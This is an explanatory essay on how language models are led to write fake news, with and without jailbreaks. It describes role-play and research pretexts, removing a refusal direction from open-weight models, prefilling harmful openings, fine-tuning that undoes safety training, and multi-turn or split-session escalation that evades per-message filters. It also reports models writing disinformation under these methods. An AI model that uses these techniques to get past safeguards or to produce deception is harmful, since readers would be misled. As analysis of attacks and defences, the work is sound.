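# Jailbreak prompts, and fake news that language models write without them

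## Three ways to get fake news from a language model

People can get fake news from a language model with a jailbreak, which is a prompt or a whole conversation written to make the model produce what it would otherwise refuse. But they may not need one. Some models will write a false news story on direct request, and almost any model will help with ordinary writing that a person can then use dishonestly. Whether fake news without a jailbreak is a separate risk depends on where the deception enters and who can notice it.

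### Models, prompts and refusals

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. By repeating this prediction many times, it can write a letter, a news article or software. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are chat assistants that run on language models.

The text a user types is a prompt, and other text usually comes before it. For instance, a newspaper that puts a chat assistant on its website will write a system prompt, a standing set of instructions (such as "answer questions about our articles" and "be polite") that the software places before whatever the reader types.

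A model trained only to predict text will continue a libel as readily as a recipe. Developers therefore add safety training to teach the model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones. Because the model learns to refuse through training, it can fail to refuse a request that is unfamiliar or cleverly framed.

### What the developer forbids and what the model refuses

Developers also publish a usage policy, a set of written rules about what customers may do with the model. These rules apply whether or not the model refuses requests that break them.

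The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's products. Users may not create or spread "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person", and a separate rule covers false or misleading information about candidates, parties and voting. Another section covers influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. It forbids users to invent media outlets to mislead people about where a story comes from, conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence the public, or distribute content through "networks of fake or ostensibly independent outlets". According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited all this in rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and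 gathered them together after finding that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms were using Claude to run fabricated news sites.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, are shorter and broader. Customers may not use the company's services "to manipulate or deceive people", and the examples include deceit, impersonation and "foreign or domestic election interference". The list has no separate rule for false news, which falls under deceit.

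All of these are rules for people. A user who breaks them may get a warning or lose the account, whether or not the model wrote what the user wanted. A refusal proves little about whether a user broke them. Anthropic now writes of its automatic safeguards that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared this new sentence with the previous version of the policy, in which Anthropic said that it might block outputs "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", as though every block meant a violation. The new wording is more accurate, because a safeguard may stop a novelist who is doing nothing wrong, and a model may write a forbidden article the first time somebody asks for it.

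Many of these rules concern what people do with a text and have little to do with its wording, which complicates the case of fake news. Under the election rules on OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a campaign may use the company's models to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to produce emails, text messages or posts for mass distribution. Messages tailored to particular voters are not allowed even if a human reviews each one before it goes out. The same paragraph in praise of a candidate can therefore be acceptable in a speech and breach the policy in ten thousand text messages, so nobody could tell from the paragraph alone whether it breaks the rules.

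### Fake news, disinformation and true sentences

In *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election*, the economists Allcott and Gentzkow (2017) define fake news as news articles that are "intentionally and verifiably false, and could mislead readers". "Intentionally" excludes honest mistakes, such as a false report that Donald Trump had ordered a bust of Martin Luther King Jr. removed from the Oval Office. "Verifiably" excludes conspiracy theories, which are hard to prove true or false. The definition also excludes satire, but only if nobody is likely to take it for fact. Allcott and Gentzkow still count as fake news a July 2016 story from the site WTOE 5 News that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump. The site's "About" page described its contents as fantasy, but the article carried no such notice, and people shared it more than a million times on Facebook.

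They do not count a report as fake news if it is slanted or misleading but not false. They call fake news "distortion", meaning that a publisher reports things that are false, and slant "filtering", meaning that a publisher chooses which true things to report.

*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), a large test of whether models will write fake news, uses the 2017 definition and attributes the intention to the user, even though the model writes the article. It covers cases where a person deliberately gets a model to write a false article, and leaves out false statements that models make by accident. This seems the right place to draw the line, because a chatbot that gets the date of a council meeting wrong has made a mistake, and the remedy is a more accurate chatbot.

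*Information disorder* (Wardle and Derakhshan, 2017), a report for the Council of Europe, called the term "fake news" inadequate and proposed three terms in its place. Misinformation is false information that someone spreads without meaning harm. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone spreads to cause harm, and the usual example is the leak of hacked emails from Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Disinformation becomes misinformation when a reader who believes it passes it on.

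Wardle (2023), in *Misunderstanding Misinformation*, calls the scheme "an overly simple, tidy framework I no longer find useful". One part of the original complaint still stands, though. Most of the content that people were calling fake was genuine material taken out of context, and it seldom looked like news.

*Understanding Information disorder*, a guide from First Draft, an organisation that trained journalists to deal with such material, gives many examples of genuine content presented misleadingly. After the terrorist attack on Westminster Bridge in London in 2017, an account run by a Russian disinformation campaign posted a real photograph of a Muslim woman walking past a victim while looking at her phone. The post implied that she did not care, but she was in shock, was speaking to a relative and had looked away out of respect. In 2018 a Facebook post about a "caravan" of migrants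 heading for the United States used a real photograph of Syrian refugees on Lesbos, taken three years earlier. First Draft says the method is popular partly because automated filters are less likely to catch genuine content in a misleading frame, and because fact-checking schemes sometimes rule such content ineligible. There is little doubt that the method is common, but the guide offers cases and no count, so the claim that *most* deceptive content is of this kind rests on the judgement of people who spent years looking at it.

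As with photographs, a writer can deceive using only true sentences, by leaving out the one that would explain the others. Wardle and Derakhshan's definition of "disinformation" is too narrow to include this, because it covers only false content. Anthropic's rule against disinformation also covers misleading information. This wider sense is more useful for language models, so disinformation here means false or misleading content that somebody spreads in order to deceive.

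### One story, three routes

In the invented town of Brackwater, the public library shuts for two weeks in August while roofers replace the slates. Earlier in the year, the council voted to sell two public buildings, a disused garage and a storage shed. A resident with a grudge against the council wants the neighbours to believe it is selling the library. A language model might help in three ways.

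The first way is to use a jailbreak. The resident asks for a news report that the council has secretly sold the library to a parking company, and the model refuses. The resident then rewords the request to hide or excuse its purpose, and the model writes the article. Both the false article and the method break the developers' rules. OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards", and Anthropic explicitly forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation.

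The resident may not need a disguise. A plain request asks openly for false or misleading content, and if the model complies, the resident gets the same article about the parking company with less effort. A plain request that also calls the content fake news or disinformation is a labelled request. The developer still forbids the article, but the resident has defeated no safeguard, because none came into play. Whether a given wording works depends on the model, so the resident needs a jailbreak only if the model refuses the plain request.

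The third route begins with a permitted task, one that breaks no rule on its face, such as translating or rewriting. Suppose the resident gives the model four true notes: the library locked its doors on Monday; the sign on the door gives no date for reopening; the council voted in the spring to sell two public buildings; and it has not announced what it will do with the money. The resident asks for a short, neutral news item. The notes leave out that the library closed for roof work and that the two buildings are a garage and a shed, so most readers will conclude that the library is for sale. The model writes an eighty-word item, and the resident posts it on a website that poses as the town's old newspaper.

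That last request could have come from an honest reporter in a hurry, and there is nothing improper in having a model write up council business. Rijo points out that the previous version of Anthropic's policy treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and a notice that AI was involved, and that the high-risk list no longer includes it. The resident, by contrast, does break Anthropic's rules, by inventing a media outlet to mislead people about where the item came from. The item itself is arguably also "misleading information" about the council, but only someone who knows about the roof could see that, and the model has only the four notes. The task is permitted only in the sense that it looks permitted to anyone who sees just the conversation.

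The item about the library is also not fake news by Allcott and Gentzkow's definition, because it filters facts but does not distort them. A researcher who counted fake news articles by that definition would not record it. A permitted task can produce fake news in the strict sense too, for example when the resident writes the false story about the parking company unaided and asks the model only to translate it. The story is already false before the model translates it, and the translation makes it available to more readers.

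### The attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests the model carries out ÷ requests made

If a tester sends 200 requests and gets 150 articles, the rate is 75%. For plain requests, which involve no attack, this fraction is better called a compliance rate. Kaneko and colleagues measure the rate both with and without an attack. They give each model a plain request to rewrite a real news article with invented details. They then send a labelled request, which opens by stating that the task is to generate fake news, and versions that carry one of five jailbreaks. All of these ask for the same false story, so a reader can compare the rates directly. The test has no condition for permitted tasks.

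The fraction measures only compliance. Kaneko and colleagues count any output that is not a refusal as a success, so a clumsy article about a village library counts the same as a convincing report that a bank has failed. They score harmfulness separately, as the average of eight marks from 0 to 4, including marks for how closely the article resembles professional reporting, how widely the damage might spread, and how hard the text pushes readers to act. Three language models read the output and give these marks. No member of the public saw the articles, so the scores don't show whether people would believe them.

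The rate also depends on which requests the tester chose. A model will probably refuse a request for gossip about a rugby club less often than a request for a false report of a massacre, so percentages from different tests are seldom comparable.

For permitted tasks, the fraction of requests that a model carries out doesn't measure failure. A model that people use for translation should carry out nearly every request to translate. Developers have already met a version of this problem, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. The election test in Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* therefore pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones and checks that the model declines the harmful ones and helps with the legitimate ones. This works as long as someone can sort the requests in advance, but the four notes about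 the Brackwater library could go in either set, depending on who sends them.

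## How models learn to refuse, and why the refusal can fail

A language model that has only learned to predict text rarely refuses. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two such models. Meta's Llama-2-7B wrote something harmful in 68.6% of cases and Google's Gemma-7B in 85.4%. The chat versions of the same models, which had gone through safety training, did so in 0% and 2.1% of cases. So safety training works, at least when the user asks directly. Most of what researchers know about how it works and how it fails comes from small models like these, because anyone can download them and examine their internals.

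### From continuing text to declining requests

Pretraining produces a raw model by teaching it to predict text. Each time the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the developer's software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. A raw model may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

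Developers then train it on example dialogues, in which a request comes with the answer that a good assistant would give. Where the request is harmful, the answer declines. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining. For each token of the example answer, the software computes a loss,

loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. If the model thought "cannot" had a 1% chance of following "I", the loss is 4.6. Once training has raised the chance to 90%, the loss is about 0.1 and there is little left to correct.

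Examples show the model only one good answer to each request. Preference training also teaches it which of two passable answers is better. The model writes several answers to a request, people mark the ones they prefer, and a second model learns to predict those marks and scores new answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the scoring model and trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

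Collecting human judgements is slow, and a model can take over much of the work if it has written rules to judge by. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and the rewritten answers become training examples. A model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its judgements replace human ones. The principles shape the finished model only through the answers chosen using them, so the model does not execute them as a computer executes a program.

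### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offered two explanations of why jailbreaks worked on the chat models of the day. One, which they called competing objectives, is that a chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. A pretext such as research or teaching does this by making the helpful answer look more valuable. An instruction about style can also do it if the model can't follow it and still refuse.

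Wei and colleagues tried the second method on OpenAI's GPT-4, using 32 harmful requests based on ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests without a jailbreak, and with 25% when the prompt ruled out the usual vocabulary of refusal. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies, compliance fell to zero. This control shows that the increase came from the content of the rules and not from the extra text alone.

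The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore be able to process a request in a form that it was never trained to refuse. GPT-4 could decode questions written in a standard computer encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits, and it complied with 34% of the harmful requests encoded this way. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it couldn't decode them.

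Codes are an unusual example, but Wei and colleagues also mention one much closer to fake news. A user asks, with hardly any disguise, for an article like those on a website known for fake news. Pretraining exposed the model to the site's style, but safety training may never have covered it.

Training against known jailbreaks helped only with those jailbreaks. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every request framed as role-play, apparently because the company had trained it to. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 methods the researchers tried got an answer. On a further 317 requests, at least one of the three best methods worked for 96% of requests to GPT-4 and 99% of requests to Claude.

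Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem. Competing objectives arise from what training rewards, whatever the model's size, and each new ability adds another form of request that safety training has to cover. They could only infer this two-part explanation, because neither company had published its training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it "a prominent hypothesis". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reported further evidence of mismatched generalisation, from attacks that combine methods a model can resist individually.

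The two explanations overlap in practice. A pretext may work because it appeals to helpfulness or because the safety examples contained few pretexts of that kind, and a success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

### Only a few words deep

Qi and colleagues studied where in an answer safety training has its effect. Llama's chat version began 96.1% of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then took raw models, which had no safety training, and began each of their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These five words produced most of the effect of safety training because text that begins with an apology and a "cannot" seldom goes on to give instructions.

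They also compared the raw and chat versions token by token. Both versions read the same harmful answers, and at each position the researchers measured how far apart the two sets of predictions were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability that the chat model gives to the next token w, q(w) is the raw model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the two models agree completely, D is zero. D was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that, so the chat model's later predictions were close to those of the raw model, which had no safety training.

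It is easy to see how a model could look safe in this condition. The probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model unlikely to start one. The model would still finish a harmful answer that had already been started. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama's chat version produced harmful text 42.1% of the time, and with forty tokens it did so 57.0% of the time. The same weakness makes safety training easy to undo. After six small rounds of further training on 100 harmful examples, the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its probabilities for the early tokens had changed the most.

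Training gives models little practice at stopping partway through a harmful answer. People writing example dialogues would not naturally write one in which the assistant gives half a set of harmful instructions and then refuses to continue. In preference training, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings it would need to learn to recover from.

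*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Once an answer has begun with a refusal, even the raw model can predict much of the rest, so there is little for training to correct there. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the raw model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its predictions to a change in the parameters is less than C√(2ε), where C is a constant that depends on the model. This limit is a fifth of C when ε is 0.02 and a fiftieth when ε is 0.0002. The theorem describes an idealised form of the effect, because in their measurements on two Llama models the probability of the exact next token rose sharply after the opening but only to around one half.

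One remedy for training data that never shows a recovery is to add examples that do. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off within its first 100 tokens and turns into a refusal. After further training on these, the success rate of attacks that supply the first five tokens of a harmful answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, with almost no loss of quality on ordinary requests. The success rate of jailbreaks that append a string of characters found by automatic search fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions.

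The protection also weakened as the harmful text got longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models off with much longer stretches of it. Models with this kind of recovery training refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100. Their remedy does not change the model's parameters. Chat software places a marker in the text where the assistant's turn begins, and safety training has taught the model to refuse just after that marker. Zhang and colleagues insert the marker again at intervals while the model is writing, let it continue briefly on a side branch, and stop the answer if a refusal appears there. This brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 tokens.

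Other work since has changed the training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training. Between positions 20 and 100 of an answer, it suppressed unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation and commits to a decision before it replies, and the effect of the training spreads across the assessment instead of concentrating in the first words. These methods are advances on the models of 2024, but they all assume that the model can recognise the text as harmful when it re-examines it.

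Tian and Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney applied the idea of shallow safety training to disinformation. A commercial model refused when they asked it for disinformation about Australian political parties. They then presented the same request as a simulation and gave the model the role of a marketing assistant, and it wrote a campaign that falsely described the Labor Party's pensions policy as a kind of inheritance tax. The campaign included posts for each platform and suggested pictures. The researchers compare the model to a nightclub guard who checks identification without knowing why anyone should be kept out.

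Tian and Rizoiu's result is believable, but it is weak evidence for their explanation. Qi and colleagues changed the beginning of the answer but not the request, whereas Tian and Rizoiu changed the request. Competing objectives or mismatched generalisation would explain Tian and Rizoiu's result just as well. Their comparison also implies that the model has no representation of harm, but studies of models' internal workings suggest otherwise.

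### A direction for refusal

As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, known as activations, which it updates layer by layer. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, and the difference between two points as a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, gave models 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

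refusal direction = average activations on harmful instructions − average activations on harmless ones

They did this at several positions and layers and kept the direction that worked best. In 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma refused to give the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

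In one of their examples, Llama-3 8B declined to write a fake news article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. With the refusal direction removed, it wrote a sensational exposé with anonymous insiders. The model could already write such a story in a tabloid style before safety training taught it to refuse, and users can remove that refusal from an open-weight model.

Arditi and colleagues cautioned that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger" and lead to refusal only indirectly. They also had no access to the large commercial models. Researchers have since used the same subtraction on newer models, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But according to the survey of this work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, which weakens the claim that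 there is only one.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to pointing out that a question lacks necessary information. They compared the directions for these kinds by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions were related but distinct. Strengthening any one of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. Removing the safety direction stopped refusals on safety grounds but left between 30% and 50% of the refusals that had other causes, such as missing information. The idea of a single refusal direction therefore describes fairly well how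 to control refusal from outside, but is too simple to describe what happens inside the model.

For fake news, the most useful refinement is a 2025 finding that *Minionese* attributes to Zhao and colleagues. They separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in the middle of answers. Using the activations at their reinserted marker, a simple classifier distinguished harmful text from harmless with over 99.5% accuracy, even while the model was continuing the harmful text. Tian and Rizoiu's guard may therefore recognise a harmful request and still let it through.

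### A refusal at the end of the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A tester who reads only the answer may record a refusal and miss what the model wrote before it. *CoT is Not the Chain of Truth*, a February 2026 paper, found that a model asked for fake news can develop the false story in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer. Switching on the reasoning mode raised the risk significantly.

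The paper traces the effect to attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. For each head, the researchers worked out how its output responds to small changes in its input, and summarised the response with measures of stability, geometry and energy. Promptfoo's *CoT Divergence Safety Illusion*, an entry in the software company's catalogue of model weaknesses, reports that during unsafe reasoning the important heads are unusually sensitive to small changes, the direction of their output drifts, and its energy is spread out. These heads sit close together, typically between 30% and 60% of the way through the model's layers. The catalogue lists the models as Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models, with four and eight billion parameters, but the paper does not identify their exact versions.

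These models are small, so the location of a few attention heads in them doesn't show where to look in a commercial system many times larger. The finding about refusals is more general and harder to dismiss. A model can write the fake story in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. The user gets nothing if the product hides the reasoning, but if the product displays it, the user can copy the story, and an attack success rate based on final answers will still count the exchange as safe.

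*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that a model's written reasoning can be convincing without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A model may also have to describe a false story in order to judge whether to write it. The reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model decided to deceive and then changed course. Its importance for disinformation depends on how much of the story it contains. A sentence that names the false claim is of no use to anyone, but four finished paragraphs are a usable article, whatever the model wrote after them.

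### Why a recipe is easier to refuse than a news story

A recipe for a nerve agent is recognisable from its contents. The ingredients and steps make it dangerous, and it is just as dangerous when the user calls it research or has a character in a novel recite it. Some chemistry questions are borderline, but a safety trainer can collect clear examples of requests the model should decline, and the model can learn what they have in common.

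A false news story has no such ingredients. Like a true one, it has a headline, a date, a quotation from an official and a paragraph of background. If a story says that the council of Brackwater has sold its library, whether it is true depends on what happened in Brackwater, perhaps last week, long after the model's training ended. A person comparing two answers in preference training would have no reason to mark down a well-written report of the sale unless the request revealed that it was false. Many people also have good reasons to ask for news that isn't true. A novelist may need a front page announcing a war, a teacher may want an invented report for pupils to analyze, and a satirist needs to imitate the serious tone of a real newspaper for the joke to work.

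Refusal therefore depends heavily on how clearly the wording of a request shows that it is harmful. Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 for a "defamatory" article about the president, and that word was a strong clue. Without it, or with the president described as a character, the request would look much more like ones that the model ought to grant.

To compare fake news with other forbidden content, Kaneko and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite their fake news instructions to ask for toxic or socially biased text instead. Every model they tested was more likely to reject the rewritten versions. They attribute this to developers working on toxicity and bias while overlooking fake news. That is probably part of the explanation, and if it were the whole explanation, more training examples would close the gap. But we would also expect this result if fake news is harder to recognise, since an insult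 can usually be identified from the text alone.

Their other experiment partly supports the more hopeful view. They asked models to pick out fake articles that the models themselves had written, and compared the answers with those of a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe did better, which suggests that the models' activations distinguish false from factual news more clearly than their answers do. A developer might use that signal to stop a model from inventing a sale to a parking company. It would help much less with the four notes about the library, because every sentence in that item is true.

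## Role-play, false pretexts and multi-step conversations

Whether a model refuses depends largely on how a request is presented, so someone who wants a forbidden text can present the same request differently. People who write jailbreaks by hand give the model a role to play, claim a respectable purpose, say that earlier rules no longer apply, or spread the request over a long conversation. Many jailbreaks combine several of these methods.

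### Roles and fiction

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character, usually one with no objection to lying, or asks for the forbidden text as part of a story. The content is the same as in a plain request, but writing it now seems like part of playing the role or telling the story. Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations apply here. Staying in character competes with refusing, and safety training may have covered few harmful requests framed as fiction.

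A fictional pretext suits fake news better than it suits most other forbidden content. A character in a novel can use a poison without the story having to give the dose. But if the plot requires a newspaper's front page, the model has to write it, and a false report has the same words inside a story as outside it.

Older models readily played characters who spread disinformation. In *Emotional Manipulation Through Prompt Engineering Amplifies Disinformation Generation*, Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2024) asked four OpenAI models to play "Sam", a character willing to produce disinformation. As Sam, the models had to write social media posts on subjects such as vaccine safety, climate change and COVID-19. The prompt openly asked for disinformation, so it was a labelled request with a role added. The researchers collected 19,800 posts and analysed them by hand. They counted a post as a success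 if it contained disinformation, and as a failure if it gave correct information or only warned against using AI to produce disinformation.

For the two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the researchers also had to describe the assistant that was going to play Sam. In the main comparison they used a neutral persona, which means that they told the model only that it was an AI assistant. They then varied the tone of the request, with these success rates:

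| Model | Polite | Neutral | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 79% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 77% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 94% |

GPT-4, the newest of the four models, complied most often, which the researchers had not expected. Tone affected GPT-3.5 Turbo the most and had no significant effect on GPT-4.

Vinay and colleagues' experiment is too weak to support their suggestion that the newer models have a form of "emotional intelligence". They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write the polite and rude requests from the neutral one, and the rude version also said that time was short and demanded the post at once. The models may have responded to the urgency or to some other accidental difference in wording. Sam also appeared in every condition, so the figures don't show how much the role contributed, and GPT-4 might have written nearly as many posts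 without it.

Some newer models resist role-play that worked on their predecessors. Bianews' *离谱！道德绑架就能让Claude生成色情内容* (2026) reports that, in tests by the technology site TechCrunch, a role-play conversation got Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5 to write sexually explicit text against Anthropic's rules, but the same approach failed on Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. These tests are only indirect evidence about fake news, because they involved sexual content.

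Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's testing, gives more direct evidence. Testers asked for tweets reacting to a political debate, written in the voices of invented people. Opus 5 declined, explaining that the tweets could serve as templates for astroturfing, which means passing off an organised campaign as the spontaneous opinion of ordinary people. Role-play fails as a disguise when a model considers, as Opus 5 did here, how the text could be used outside the fiction.

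A jailbreak also remains useful as long as the models it works on are available. Anthropic still offered all three of the older Claude models in August. Bianews reports that on one day that month, Opus 4.6 handled about 1.17 million requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

### Claimed purposes

Instead of inventing a character, a user can ask for the false article more or less openly but claim that it is for research, for a lesson on media literacy or for testing a filter. The pretext works because the model can't check it. Safety training also has to leave room for people with genuine reasons. A model that refused every researcher who asked for an example of disinformation would be little use for studying it.

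Vinay and colleagues found, almost by accident, that giving a model a good reason made it more likely to write disinformation. Before they settled on the neutral persona, they had told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to act as a helpful assistant to researchers combating disinformation. With that description and a neutral tone, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced disinformation 96% of the time and GPT-4 100%. The description also cancelled the effect of rudeness. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 94% of rude requests when told it was helping researchers, and with 28% when told it was simply an AI assistant.

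That statement was also close to the truth, because Vinay and colleagues were researchers studying disinformation. An honest explanation and a false pretext can use the same words and differ only in who types them and what that person does afterwards. The four notes about the Brackwater library were similar, since an honest reporter could also have sent them. But someone using a false pretext still has to ask for something false, which gives the model at least one warning sign.

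The models usually write the complete text, sometimes with a warning attached. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 occasionally added a note that the post was an example of disinformation, and Vinay and colleagues found no pattern in when they did so. Such a note doesn't protect readers if the user deletes it before posting. The models also wrote imitation warnings into the posts themselves, such as advice to consult a healthcare professional, which made the false claims look more responsible.

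A pretext starts to fail when the user requests more than the stated purpose requires. A teacher may need one false report for a class to analyze, but has no obvious need for two hundred versions and a timetable for posting them. Some models now look for this mismatch sooner. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, tends to raise concerns about the goal of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did, for instance by asking what an item is for before starting work on it. A determined user will lie in reply, but the lie becomes part of the conversation, and later requests may contradict it.

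### Instructions to ignore earlier rules

In the crudest jailbreaks, the user writes that the developer's instructions no longer apply, or that the model has entered a special mode in which it may answer anything. If this works, it can work for every request that follows, whether for fake news or something more harmful.

The weakness comes from how a model receives its instructions. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's own replies reach it as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give the developer's part more weight, but does not guarantee that it will. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in which models judged a text's authority partly by its style rather than by its source.

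These prompts are also the easiest to recognise, because hardly anyone with an honest purpose needs to tell a model that its rules have lapsed. A developer can collect examples and train against them, and a filter can spot one without working out what the user wants. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, found that filters now catch most prompts that break the rules openly, while requests that look ordinary get past them more often. This helps anyone seeking fake news, because a request for a news story needs little disguise to look ordinary, and telling the model that its rules are off would only draw attention to it.

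### Conversations that move by small steps

A user can also spread a request over several messages. The conversation starts on a harmless subject, each message goes slightly further than the last, and the model produces the forbidden text after many exchanges. Researchers call this a multi-turn jailbreak, a turn being one message and its reply. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), classifies 45 such methods published up to August 2026.

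The method exploits something that makes chat assistants useful. A model reads its reply off the whole conversation so far, and in a simplified version of the notation that Li and colleagues use:

reply = model(latest message, history)

new history = history + latest message + reply

Earlier turns in a conversation change how a model interprets later ones. A request for "a shorter version", for example, only makes sense in light of the text that came before it. Once the earlier turns have set up a fictional, historical or hypothetical context, a request that would have looked alarming on its own can seem like the natural next step.

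A filter that checks each message separately works from less information:

verdict = filter(latest message)

Suppose that such a filter scores each message from 0 to 100 for harmfulness and blocks anything above 60. A plain request for the story about the Brackwater library and the parking company might score 80. In a long conversation, the message that produces the finished article might only ask for a tighter opening paragraph. That message scores 5, because the false claim is in the model's earlier replies, which the filter doesn't check. Every message can therefore pass, even though the conversation produces an article that no single request could have produced. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a filter strict enough to block a request for a tighter opening would also block most ordinary editing requests.

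Li and colleagues conclude that a defence has to examine as much of the exchange as the attacker uses. They distinguish checks on a single turn, on a whole session (one complete conversation) and across several linked sessions. Reading the whole session is enough to reveal a gradual escalation, but not to detect a user who divides the work among separate conversations and combines the results elsewhere. Each of those conversations may contain nothing objectionable, and each request looks much like a permitted task.

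Long conversations may work simply because they are long. The effect of safety training might weaken as the text builds up, or the attacker might just get more attempts. Published methods rarely separate these possibilities from the effect of planning, because more carefully planned attacks also tend to run longer. Li and colleagues compared planned conversations with others that they extended to match in length or number of messages. Careful ordering of the steps contributed more than extra length or extra attempts. If that is right, capping the length of conversations would be a poor defence. They ran these experiments only on attacks that stay within one conversation, and their conclusions about attacks split across several conversations rest on analysis of how the methods work.

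Long conversations still succeed against current models more often than single requests do. Claude Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful election requests that Anthropic gave it one at a time. Anthropic also ran 12 scenarios in which a simulated user escalates step by step, ten times each, with different personas and conversation lengths. Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91% of these 120 conversations, plus or minus four points. Claude Opus 4.8, the model before it, scored 90%. Twelve scenarios are a small sample, and an inappropriate response is not necessarily one that an attacker could use. But the gap between 100% and 91% is what one would expect if models judge individual requests better than they judge the direction of a conversation.

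New models do not always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in multi-turn testing, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on influence operations.

### The Transformer test

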